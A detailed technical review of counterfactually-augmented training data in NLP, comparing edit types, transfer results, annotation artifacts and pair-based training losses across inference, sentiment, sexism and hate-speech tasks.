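Joshi and He's derivation also uses equal numbers of edits and originals, which isn't the best proportion when the edits are incomplete. At p = 1/2, a training set with no edits and one that is half edits both give 76.0%. A set with about 18% edits gives 79.3%, because the edits reduce the weight on spurious features while the unpaired originals preserve some weight on the unedited causal ones. In the Fisher analysis, a suitable blend of the two classifiers is likewise always closer to the invariant one than either is alone. Wu and colleagues' results with different proportions of Polyjuice rewrites are consistent with these findings.

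The sentence pairs have four edits per seed, so they depart from the one-to-one ratio in the other direction. A hypothesis word that no editor touches appears once under the seed's label and twice under each of the other two. If 70% of the seeds containing some word were contradictions, and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels, only 26% of the joined set's examples with that word would be contradictions, which is below the one-third expected by chance. The full set therefore slightly reverses the link between an unedited feature and the label, whether the feature is causal or spurious.

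By contrast, the size of each edit hardly matters. Workers making minimal edits probably stopped short of the opposite class's average. If they changed every causal feature but moved each one only three-quarters of the way to that average, the classifier would give the spurious features a slight negative weight, and the error would be about 0.005.

### Linear prediction and independent features

A weighted sum describes sentiment tolerably well, since praise for the acting and complaints about the plot can offset each other, but it describes inference poorly. A hypothesis follows from its premise only if every detail fits, and one wrong detail is enough for a contradiction. The model also assumes that a causal feature favours one label, which a word like "drinking" doesn't. A network that compares the two sentences might learn a general rule for spotting mismatches from verb edits and apply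 it to numbers, or it might learn only about verbs, but the linear model can't represent this difference.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* lists the independence assumption among its limitations, along with an oversimplified account of how language models extract features. For example, an editor who turns a complaint about the plot into praise may also have to soften a remark about the acting to keep the review coherent, and would then change more of the causal features than intended.

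The regression model also leaves out pretraining. In it, a feature with no covariance with the label gets no weight, because the data are unlimited and the classifier has no other source of information. A few passes through roughly a thousand edited examples won't necessarily erase what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. Incomplete edits may therefore do less damage to a pretrained model than the formula implies, but such a model may also have less to gain from them.

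Nobody can calculate p for a real dataset, because that requires a full list of its causal features and their strengths. Joshi and He instead looked at the kind of change each editor made, which they could observe, and tested whether training a classifier on one kind hurts its performance on the others.

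## Experiments that vary the kind of edit

Joshi and He sorted human edits by grammatical form, because nobody can list the causal features in real text, and tested whether a model trained on one form of edit also did well on the others. Training on one form often transferred poorly in natural language inference but usually transferred well in yes/no questions. Much of this difference comes from how they built the training sets.

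### Six types of edit

The sorting rules come from Polyjuice, Wu and colleagues' rewriting system, and compare the parts of speech and grammatical structure of the two versions. If an edit makes several changes, the rules keep the one that alters the meaning most. Joshi and He used six of Polyjuice's eight perturbation types, leaving out swapped phrases and restructured sentences.

| Type | What the editor does | Example | Inference examples | BoolQ examples |
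|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | Replaces a short phrase, leaving the rest of the structure alone | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Word replacement | Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | Only adds words | "the man" → "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | Only removes words | "the lazy person" → "the person" | 562 | 44 |
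| Number change | Changes a number or quantity word | "many children" → "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation | "is fetching" → "is not fetching" | 200 | 683 |

These counts include the seeds, so the 2,760 phrase-replacement examples in the inference data contain about 1,380 edits, and the 200 negation examples contain about 100. All six types add up to roughly 3,450 inference edits, about half of the 6,664 in the training set. Joshi and He don't explain the gap, but the rules may have failed to classify the rest. *CORE* applied Polyjuice's rules to its own machine-written edits of MNLI pairs, and about half fit none of the types.

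The types describe how an editor changed a sentence, not why its label changed. Changing "man" to "woman" and changing "eating" to "drinking" are both word replacements, although the first changes the person and the second changes the action. An editor can also use either a negation ("is not eating") or a word replacement ("is fasting") to say that someone isn't eating. The types are therefore only a rough proxy for the causal features in the formal models.

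### Training on one type of inference edit

Only the three largest inference types had enough examples for training. For each type, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and one edit of each seed. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. Each test set contained the seeds and edits of a single type.

The main results average five training runs on one sample of the data. An appendix repeats the experiment with five redrawn samples. Each cell below gives the main result, then the average over the redrawn samples. Bold marks tests on the type of edit used in training.

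| Training pairs | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Number change | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 71.4 | 76.8 / 73.8 | 74.4 / 69.1 | 69.3 / 66.8 | 65.8 / 63.6 |
| Word replacements | **79.7 / 81.8** | 68.6 / 74.0 | 71.5 / 74.9 | 69.9 / 72.4 | 66.0 / 68.8 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 / 71.1 | **79.3 / 79.0** | 70.5 / 71.7 | 66.3 / 68.2 | 55.0 / 57.8 | 69.8 / 68.8 |
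| Phrase replacements | 77.1 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 76.6 | **75.3 / 75.4** | 71.3 / 70.8 | 66.8 / 67.3 | 70.2 / 70.4 |
| Number of test examples | 406 | 376 | 640 | 206 | 80 | 250 |

In the main results, models trained on one type of edit score below the baseline in 11 of the 15 tests on other types. The model trained on word replacements scores below the baseline on all five other types, by more than six points on insertions. The largest loss is on negation, where the model trained on insertions scores 55.0% and the baseline 69.3%.

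Phrase replacements transfer best, beating the baseline on three of the five other types. Joshi and He suggest this is because the category is broad enough to cover much of what the others do.

The redrawn samples weaken this result considerably. The unedited sample used for the main results gave scores above the five-sample average on every test. Only 4 of the 15 tests on other edit types show a loss relative to that average, and all four involve the model trained on insertions. Models trained on word or phrase replacements beat the average baseline on every other type. Joshi and He say that most of their trends hold with the redrawn samples, which is true of the strong results on the training type but not of the widespread losses on other types.

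The loss on negation is still 9 points, but that test has only 80 examples, so the gap is about seven examples. Joshi and He also chose the version of each model that was most accurate on held-out data that included edits of the training type. This favoured the training type, since the chosen version may not be the best on other types.

Insertions may do worse because of the labels they tend to produce. Adding a detail such as "for money" to a hypothesis usually makes it neutral, and the rules classify an added "not" as a negation rather than an insertion. A training set made of insertions could therefore contain few edits that create a contradiction. This is a guess, because Joshi and He don't report labels by edit type.

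It would fit the result for deletions, the only other edit type on which training on insertions helps. A deletion is an insertion in reverse, and the model isn't shown which version of a pair came first. Training on insertions raises accuracy on deletions by about four points in the main results and five with redrawn samples.

### Mixing edits into ordinary data

For yes/no questions, Joshi and He used a different design because models trained only on edited BoolQ questions and their seeds did no better than guessing. They kept the training set at 9,427 questions and replaced some of the original ones with 683 CAD examples of a single type, about 7% of the total. The baseline used only the original questions.

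| Training questions | Word replacement | Negation | Phrase replacement | Number change | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ only | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| With word replacements | **77.4** | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| With negations | 63.2 | **72.9** | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| With phrase replacements | 72.3 | 64.9 | **75.6** | 70.0 | 64.9 |
| Number of test examples | 314 | 268 | 332 | 80 | 118 |

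Here accuracy falls in only 2 of the 12 tests on edit types not used in training, both times after training on negations and by less than three points. Many of the gains are large. For example, training on word replacements raises accuracy on phrase replacements by almost 12 points, more than training on phrase replacements does.

One reason is that ordinary questions still make up 93% of the training set. A model trained mostly on negated questions might learn to look only for negation, but the ordinary questions encourage it to use other features too. The inference sets lacked this safeguard because every seed came with an edit of the same type.

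The BoolQ tests also put the baseline at a disadvantage. Workers wrote the edited questions to lower the confidence of a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ, and a model trained on a few hundred of them may improve just by adapting to how the workers wrote. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on insertions by eight points, but this adaptation may explain more of the gain than anything the two types of edit have in common.

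To check the effect of mixing, Joshi and He repeated the inference experiment with 7,000 examples, of which 10% were edits of one type. The table below compares all four versions, counting only tests on edit types absent from the training edits.

| Experiment | Share of edits in training | Tests below the baseline | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, main results | 50% | 11 of 15 | 14.3 points |
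| SNLI, redrawn samples | 50% | 4 of 15 | 9.0 points |
| SNLI, mixed into ordinary pairs | 10% | 5 of 15 | 1.5 points |
| BoolQ, mixed into ordinary questions | about 7% | 2 of 12 | 2.6 points |

In the mixed SNLI set, the model trained with insertions matches the baseline on negation, at 77.3%. The benefits are smaller too. Accuracy on the edit type used in training rises by 3.6 points for word replacements, 1.2 for phrase replacements and 0.9 for insertions. The mixed set is also five times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller share of edits from that of more data. Still, a few hundred edits of one type do little harm when a model also sees thousands of ordinary examples.

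### Adding types while the total stays fixed

Joshi and He tested variety more directly by changing the number of edit types in the training set. They started with 700 seeds and 700 insertions, then added one type at a time until all six were present, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all six it was higher than with 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs.

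This rules out dataset size as the explanation, but the gain could still come from the added edit types themselves rather than from variety. The experiment starts with insertions, which transfer worst. On a combined test of all six types, the redrawn insertion sets give 66.0% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for word replacements and 70.8% for phrase replacements. Swapping some insertions for phrase replacements would therefore probably raise accuracy even if variety itself didn't help. If a half-and-half mixture scored the average of the two, it would reach 68.4%, 2.4 points above insertions alone.

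A fairer test would compare each mixture with single-type sets of the same size. If a mixture did better on MNLI than its best single type, variety would be the likely cause. If it only matched the average of its types, the gain would come from replacing poor edits with better ones. Joshi and He report neither comparison, and they added the types in only one order. Starting with phrase replacements might have produced a much flatter curve.

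### How narrow edits create artifacts

Editors who repeat the same few changes can also create or strengthen spurious features. In CAD, for example, negation words are more strongly linked to contradiction, which lowered accuracy by almost eight points on both of Joshi and He's negation tests. The standard deviations on those tests range from 1.5 to 4.6 points. If the scores are averages of five runs, like the others in the paper, each drop is at least about three standard errors.

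Negation is the rarest of the six inference types, and it probably causes trouble because editors use it predictably rather than often. A hundred negations can strengthen the link between negation and contradiction if nearly all of them create contradictions, whereas a thousand spread evenly across the labels would weaken it. Editors could have written more hypotheses that contain "not" but are still entailed, such as "The man is not awake" for a premise about a sleeping man.

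Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why more data from the same people doesn't remove a habit of this kind. Suppose that a word is equally common under two labels in the texts a writer might produce, but the writer discards a draft with probability *r* whenever the word appears under one of those labels. The share of the word's remaining occurrences that carry the other label is

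p = 1 / (2 − r).

If *r* is 0.5, the share is two-thirds whether the word appears 100 or 10,000 times in the dataset, but the z-statistic for the association rises from about 3.3 to 33. Extra data only makes the bias easier to detect, and perhaps easier for a model to learn.

Models do learn associations of this sort. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, in place of sentences, to an SNLI-trained version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. On average, the model's predicted probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with contradiction than for 50 weakly associated words. The inputs were unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may be smaller.

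CAD also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Joshi and He looked at pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Entailment was already the most common label for these pairs in the seed data, and its share was larger in the CAD set. Minimal editing makes this likely, because the easiest way to stop a hypothesis from following is to add a word that the premise lacks, and the easiest way to make it follow is to remove such a word or copy one from the premise.

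The evidence that this second bias affects models is much weaker. Joshi and He tested for it on HANS, a set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built from pairs with high word overlap, many of which are not entailments. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". On the pairs without entailment, models trained on CAD and models trained on unedited pairs both scored below 10%, so CAD could not have lowered the score much.

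The word-overlap test in *PairCFR* adds a phrase to each hypothesis that lowers its overlap with the premise. Training on CAD raised accuracy on this test, whereas a model that relied more on overlap should do worse, so the result suggests that CAD did not increase that reliance.

Edits to film reviews also concentrate on a few words. *CORE* reports z-statistics for words in the 1,700 seed reviews combined with their human edits. "Great" reached 19.4 as a positive word, and "bad" and "worst" reached almost 17 as negative words. When machine-written edits replaced the human ones, the figures fell to between 10 and 12. But about 41% of the machine-written reviews had the wrong label, which weakens any association between words and labels. The difference in repetitiveness between human and machine edits may therefore be smaller than these numbers suggest.

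### Whether narrowness explains the weak transfer

Joshi and He argue that human edits lack variety, and that this is why CAD transfers no better than ordinary examples. The first claim is about the data and the second is about training.

There is fairly good evidence that edits are narrow, and it is strongest at the level of individual words. Editors of inference pairs associate negation with contradiction, and editors of reviews repeatedly use "great" and "bad".

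The counts by type are less convincing. Three types account for 84% of the classified inference edits, but the most common, phrase replacement, could include almost any change of meaning. Nobody has sorted the differences between ordinary SNLI hypotheses for the same premise in this way, so it's unclear whether editors make a narrower range of changes than people who write from scratch.

There is less evidence that a narrow range of edit types causes the weak transfer. Training only on insertions does seem to hurt performance on other types, as Joshi and He would predict from Proposition 1, but nobody trains on insertions alone in practice. The released inference CAD contains all six types, and a 1,400-example sample of all six did better than unedited pairs on MNLI. At full size, the same kind of data scored almost four points lower than unedited pairs with RoBERTa. The sample and the full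 set contain the same types, so a shortage of types can't by itself explain why the advantage disappeared.

A weaker form of the explanation could still be right if later edits repeat the same reasons for a contradiction within each type. Sorting edits by grammatical form can't detect this repetition. The full CAD set also has more edits per seed than the small sample, which could produce the same result. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the reasons for each label change while holding the number of seeds and edits constant, and Joshi and He did not run one.

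### Attempts to get more varied edits

The original instructions probably encouraged narrow editing. Kaushik and colleagues told workers to make no unnecessary changes, and the quickest way to obey is to swap one decisive word. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists the older requirement of minimal edits among the principles given to human editors, but it also lists diversity, with varied changes to adjectives, entities and events. The two principles conflict to some extent, since the smallest change is often the most obvious one.

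Other proposals would change what annotators see. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could direct crowdworkers towards particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues suggest showing people images instead of text, or asking them to include randomly chosen words, so that the prompt doesn't steer everyone towards the same wording. They also recommend collecting training and test data by different processes, so that a habit a model learns in training wouldn't raise its test score.

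In an experiment in *CORE*, people edited 200 MNLI hypotheses to reverse their relation to the premise. In one condition they worked unaided, and in the other they saw three sentences that a search system had retrieved as possible sources of ideas. Both groups were told not to "just use negations or antonyms". For the premise "You never call", an unaided editor wrote "You always call or webcam", while an editor with retrieved sentences wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!"

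Edits made with the retrieved sentences were much further from their originals. Average edit distance rose from 0.48 to 0.77, and self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, fell from 0.31 to 0.09. Self-BLEU normally compares texts in a collection with one another, but *CORE* describes it as a comparison between each edit and its original, so neither measure shows whether the edits differed more from one another. An edit distance of 0.77 suggests that many of these hypotheses were closer to rewrites than to minimal edits.

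The two groups of editors weren't comparable either. Crowdworkers did poor work when they had the retrieved sentences, so the researchers gave that condition to computer science graduate students, who might have written more inventive edits than crowdworkers even without the sentences. Nobody trained a model on the edits, so the experiment didn't measure transfer.

Wu and colleagues generated rewrites with Polyjuice and paid people only to label them. To avoid repetition, they picked rewrites that differed as much as possible from those already selected in the words changed, the type of edit and the sentence structure. In a pilot study on inference, randomly chosen rewrites were no better than the same number of ordinary examples. They then aimed the rewrites at particular patterns, such as prepositions, so that "beneath him" might become "next to him".

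The experiment compared three ways of adding 1,574 examples to 20,000 SNLI pairs. On a diagnostic test of broad language abilities, accuracy was 56.0% with ordinary pairs, 56.4% with human CAD and 57.5% with targeted machine rewrites. On DNC, another challenge set, the figures were 54.5%, 55.8% and 57.7%, in the same order. Neither kind of edit consistently improved accuracy on MNLI. The results suggest that the choice of what to change matters more than variety alone, though the machine rewrites also differed from the human edits in other ways.

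Experiments can also vary the seeds while keeping the editing instructions the same. In *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose seeds whose predicted labels had changed most during training, grouped them by similarity, and picked one from each group for editing. The main experiments used existing human edits instead of new ones. Without the grouping step, out-of-domain accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.2% on one inference task and from 51.3% to 45.2% on another, so a varied set of seeds seems to help even when the editing instructions don't change.

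The same system reached 51.0% accuracy on the Negation stress test after training on small sets of SNLI pairs and their edits, compared with 41% to 45% for systems trained on equal numbers of unedited pairs. Human edits therefore don't have to make models worse at handling negation. But Deng and colleagues also changed the training procedure to focus the model on the differences between each original and its edit, and they don't report how much of the gain on negation came from that change.

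## Training methods that use the link between original and edit

Most studies shuffle originals and edits together as ordinary training examples, so the classifier gets no information about which edit belongs to which original. A few research groups have added a term to the training loss, the quantity a model minimises as it learns, to supply this information. They mostly report gains of one to four points over ordinary training on the same CAD. With these gains, CAD often outperforms the same number of unedited examples, but similar losses also improve training on unedited data, and with the stronger models CAD then leads by less than a point.

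### Aligning the gradient with the edit

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, treat each edit as a direction. A classifier represents a text as a vector x and computes a score f(x) for, say, the positive label. The gradient of f at x is the direction in which a small change to x would raise the score fastest. If x_i is a negative review and x_j is the positive version that an editor made from it, then moving from x_i to x_j should raise the score. The added loss penalises the classifier when its gradient g_i points elsewhere:

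L_GS = 1 − g_i·(x_j − x_i) / (‖g_i‖ ‖x_j − x_i‖).

This is 0 when the two directions match and 2 when they are opposite. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λ times L_GS. (For a positive seed, one has to reverse the sign of the difference, which the paper's formula doesn't show.)

Words the editor left unchanged occur in both versions and largely cancel out of x_j − x_i, so the method pushes the classifier further towards the edited words. In the linear model of partial editing, the average difference lies only along the edited causal features, and regression on CAD already finds that direction with unlimited data. Gradient alignment might help a classifier find it from fewer examples, but it can't restore any weight to "wooden".

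Teney and colleagues used very small models that average a text's word vectors, and combined the outputs of six copies of each. Their out-of-domain accuracies were:

| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| CAD, ordinary loss | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| CAD, gradient alignment | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| CAD, alignment with random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

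On sentiment, alignment scores 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than ordinary training on CAD. The table's baseline is training on the seeds alone, but a separate plot for sentiment shows that alignment also beats training on the same number of unedited reviews. The supplement gives a limit of 32 tokens per text, which is puzzling because these reviews average about 184. A model that saw so little of each review would miss many of the edits, yet this one labelled 91.2% of the edited test reviews correctly.

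There is no equal-size comparison for natural language inference. Ordinary training on CAD lowered the MNLI score by 3.6 points, and alignment recovered that loss and added 0.8 points. That is a small gain for a CAD set five times as large as the seed set, and more unedited pairs would probably have done better.

The control with random pairs also weakens the case that true pairs explain the gain on inference. Aligning gradients with the differences between unrelated texts raised MNLI accuracy from 42.4% to 45.7%, three-quarters of the gain from true pairs. Most of the benefit seems to come from constraining the gradient at all. On sentiment, the same control ruined the classifier, which Teney and colleagues take as evidence that the true pairs matter. But they set λ to 20 for sentiment and 0.01 for inference, and strongly aligning gradients with arbitrary directions would ruin any classifier.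 Tuning λ separately for the random pairs would have made the control fairer.

### Correcting for "myopia"

*Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has nearly the opposite goal of correcting myopia, the neglect of causal features that editors left unchanged. The longer journal version, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, bases this diagnosis on its Fisher analysis, in which training on CAD gives those features no weight.

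The paper also derives the best blend of the CAD classifier and one trained on unedited data. The second classifier's share should be |Φ_u|² / (|Φ_u|² + |Φ_r|²), where Φ_u and Φ_r are its weights on unedited causal features and on spurious ones. With Joshi and He's numbers and half the causal signal edited, that share is a third, and blending raises the cosine with the ideal weights from 0.71 to 0.82. But the blend doesn't identify which unedited features are causal, so it restores a third of the weight on "horror" along with a third of the weight on "wooden".

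Fan and colleagues add two constraints to the training loss. One, borrowed from invariant risk minimisation, treats originals and edits as separate environments. It measures how much rescaling the model's outputs would reduce the loss in each environment, and penalises the model unless that amount is zero in both. This favours features that predict the label equally well in originals and edits.

It is hard to see why that would cure myopia. If the editor leaves a complaint about the acting unchanged, the complaint predicts the right label in the original and the wrong one in the edit, just as the word "horror" does. A consistency test should therefore reject both and keep only the edited features.

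The other constraint uses the pairs. It splits a text's vector into a part that affects the prediction and a remainder, h_⊥, that doesn't, then penalises ‖h_⊥ − h*_⊥‖², the squared distance between the remainders of an original and its edit. The remainder stands in for the spurious features, which should be the same in both versions.

The table gives the journal version's figures for average out-of-domain accuracy after training on human-edited data. The inference tests are the two halves of MNLI, and the sentiment tests are SST-2, Amazon and Yelp.

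| Task | Model | Seeds alone | CAD | CAD with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | LSTM | 35.5 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| | BERT | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| Sentiment | LSTM | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| | BERT | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |

The constraints add 1.2 points for BERT and 1.7 for RoBERTa on inference. A gain of 1.7 points would turn the tie that Huang and colleagues found between CAD and unedited data into a small lead for CAD, but it is less than half of the 3.8 points by which CAD trailed in Joshi and He's test. Both versions of the paper also plot results for equal amounts of unedited data, and the constrained models improve on ordinary CAD in those plots.

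The sentiment gain for BERT shows how fragile such differences are. With ordinary training on CAD, BERT's accuracy is 89.0% in the conference version and 88.4% in the journal version. The constrained model's figures are identical in both, so the gain grew from 1.1 to 1.7 points only because the baseline was lower. In the conference version, the constraints also lowered accuracy on original IMDb reviews from 88.9% to 84.7%. Neither version reports how much results vary between runs.

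The journal version's examples of myopia are more persuasive than its averages. One is a positive SST-2 sentence that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on unedited reviews classifies it as positive with 99% confidence. After training on CAD, the model leans towards negative, and adding the constraints returns it to positive with 78% confidence. "Predictable" is one of the words that Kaushik and colleagues' workers inserted to make a review negative, so this is the error one would expect from a model that relies on edited words and gives too little weight to "but". The paper shows only five such cases, all chosen by hand.

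### Contrastive losses at equal size

*PairCFR* has the most useful evidence, because it reran both of these methods against the same number of unedited examples. Its own method uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of texts that share a label and pushes apart those that don't. For a text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ e^(s_ip/τ) / (e^(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n e^(s_in/τ)) ],

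where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant. The sum covers every text n in the current batch that has a different label, including the edited versions of i. The model minimises a weighted average of this and the ordinary loss.

*PairCFR* argues that an original and its edit differ only in the edited features, so learning to separate them teaches the model nothing about the other features. Other texts in the batch differ in many ways, which encourages the model to use unedited features as well. The paper presents this as a proof, but it derives only that all features influence the training updates. It does not show whether causal features gain more than spurious ones.

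Every row in the table uses the same number of training examples. The sentiment score is the average over Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2, and the MNLI score is the average over its two halves.

| Data | Loss | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Ordinary | 85.4 | 87.1 | 58.4 | 70.8 |
| Unedited | Contrastive, with back-translated copies | 85.8 | 89.3 | 58.2 | 71.5 |
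| Unedited | Contrastive, with selected counterexamples | 86.4 | 89.5 | 52.1 | 71.1 |
| CAD | Ordinary | 86.3 | 87.6 | 59.7 | 70.6 |
| CAD | Gradient alignment | 86.6 | 88.1 | 61.2 | 71.4 |
| CAD | Fan and colleagues' constraints | 86.3 | 89.0 | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| CAD | *PairCFR* | 87.7 | 89.9 | 61.4 | 72.0 |

With RoBERTa, *PairCFR* beats ordinary training on unedited data by 2.7 points on sentiment and 1.2 on MNLI, so a better loss can close the gap. However, a contrastive loss also improves RoBERTa when it trains on unedited data, and *PairCFR* leads the better of the two results from unedited data by only 0.4 points on sentiment and 0.5 on MNLI. With BERT, the lead in the same comparison is larger, at 1.2 points on sentiment and 3.0 on MNLI.

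The older methods performed worse here than in their own papers. Fan and colleagues' constraints added only 0.4 points for BERT and 0.3 for RoBERTa on MNLI, and lowered Sentence-BERT's score by 6.6. Gradient alignment helped BERT and RoBERTa but lowered the scores of T5, a pretrained model that generates its answers as text, by 1.4 points on MNLI and 1.9 on sentiment. The experimenters may have tuned these methods less carefully than their own.

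One comparison favours CAD more clearly, because CAD matched the results of an unedited training set more than twice its size. T5 trained on the 8,300 CAD pairs with the contrastive loss reached 71.4% on MNLI, against 70.6% with 20,000 unedited pairs and apparently the same loss. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

*PairCFR* also tests the effect of placing each original in the same batch as its edits instead of shuffling them. This pairing improved BERT and RoBERTa by 0.2 to 0.5 points under the ordinary loss and by 0.5 to 0.8 under the contrastive loss, but it lowered T5's MNLI accuracy by 1.1 points under the ordinary loss. Leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss, a change unrelated to pairing, improved BERT by 0.8 points on MNLI.

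Pairing had one large effect, on RoBERTa's accuracy on the Negation test. Shuffled CAD had cut that accuracy from 52.5% to 45.8%, and putting pairs in the same batch raised it to 54.4% without changing the loss function. This suggests that some of the harm from predictable negations depends on how the edits are presented during training. But BERT, Sentence-BERT and T5 gained less than a point from the same change, and RoBERTa scored even higher, 56.9%, with unedited pairs and back-translated copies.

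### Pair losses tested on machine-written edits

*CREST* links the two versions of a text through rationales, the words a model uses for its decision. Its classifier, SPECTRA, first selects a limited share of the words and then predicts the label from those words alone. Let z and z̃ mark the words selected in the original and the edit. The training loss is

L = L_original + αL_edit + λ(‖z − z*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃*‖²),

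where z* marks the words that the editing system chose to replace and z̃* marks the words it put in. The last term rewards the classifier for basing its decision on the places where the two versions differ. Like gradient alignment, it directs attention towards the edit.

*CREST* used this loss only with machine-written edits and added the human edits as ordinary examples. Its baseline used the full original training data, about 22,500 reviews for sentiment. The human edits enlarge that set by only 8%, so the increase in size should have little effect.

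| Training | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 65.3 |
| With human edits | 76.6 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 89.1 | 65.0 |
| With machine edits | 76.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 65.5 |
| With machine edits and the rationale loss | 77.3 | 81.1 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 65.1 |

Human edits added about half a point on sentiment and nothing on MNLI. Adding the rationale loss to training on machine edits raised sentiment results by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Simply adding fewer machine edits, equal to 4% of the training set and filtered for correct labels, did better than the rationale loss on three of the four sentiment tests. The loss might suit human edits, since comparing the original with the edit shows exactly which words a person changed, but *CREST* didn't test this.

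More recent work has made little use of the pairing between originals and human edits. *iFlip* (2026), a system for generating counterfactuals, adds both human and machine edits to the training data as ordinary examples. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a pairwise loss, but on edits written by a GPT model. The loss requires each original to lie closer to a copy of itself with some unimportant words blanked out than to its edited opposite. On a hard subset of MNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 73.6% when trained on the originals alone, 68.8% after ordinary training on the machine edits, and 71.6% after ordinary training on human edits. Using the machine edits with the blanked copies and the new loss raised the score to 74.5%, but most of that improvement over ordinary training only recovered accuracy lost by training on the machine edits.

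## Tests on sexism and hate speech

Under ordinary training, classifiers for sexism and hate speech do better on posts from a new source when edited examples replace some of the originals and the training set stays the same size. The hate speech classifiers seem to get better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, but much of the gain for sexism comes from flagging more posts of every kind, including harmless ones that mention women or men.

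### Two collections of edits

For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues gathered tweets and statements from psychological questionnaires, had five crowdworkers label each text, and asked workers to remove the sexism from the sexist ones with as few changes as possible. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Workers wrote 2,247 edits of 1,303 texts, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that still read as sexist. Nobody edited harmless texts to make them sexist.

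An edited tweet cost about 1.7 times as much as a new one (the cost ratio r), assuming five people labelled each. Five labels at 6 cents each came to 30 cents, and writing an edit added 20 cents. The edits also added non-sexist tweets, which were already easy to find, since only 8 of 678 tweets from one of the sources turned out to be sexist.

The hate-speech edits come from a larger project described in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators, paid £16 an hour, wrote about 41,000 texts over four rounds. They wrote most of the originals to fool a RoBERTa classifier, so even the unedited texts are synthetic. From the second round on, half the texts were edits, about 15,000 in all. Some edits made hateful texts non-hateful, and others did the reverse.

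Annotators were told to make realistic edits that clearly met the new label and to vary them as much as possible, with minimal change as the lowest priority. They redirected an attack from a minority to "the local council", replaced hostility with praise, negated the attack, or quoted it to comment on it. Another annotator checked each edit. Agreement on the original texts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, so the later labels are more open to dispute.

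Over the four rounds, accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short posts, about 69% of them hateful, that test for specific weaknesses such as mistaking a denial of hate for hate. This improvement can't be attributed to the edits, because the later classifiers also had more data and new kinds of original text. Vidgen and colleagues left a comparison of originals and edits to future work.

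### Results at equal size

Sen and colleagues, including many of the researchers who had collected the sexism edits, ran that comparison in 2021. They kept the training set the same size and replaced some originals with edits. Edits made up half of the hate-speech set but only a quarter of the sexism set, where they could replace only non-sexist examples. The out-of-domain tests were about 3,400 English posts from EXIST, a 2021 competition on detecting sexism, and 3,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on hate against women and immigrants. No test set contained edits. The scores are macro F1.

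| Task | Classifier | In-domain: originals → CAD | Out-of-domain: originals → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

Training on CAD lowers every in-domain score and raises every out-of-domain score. The largest out-of-domain gain is ten points, for BERT on sexism, from a baseline not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

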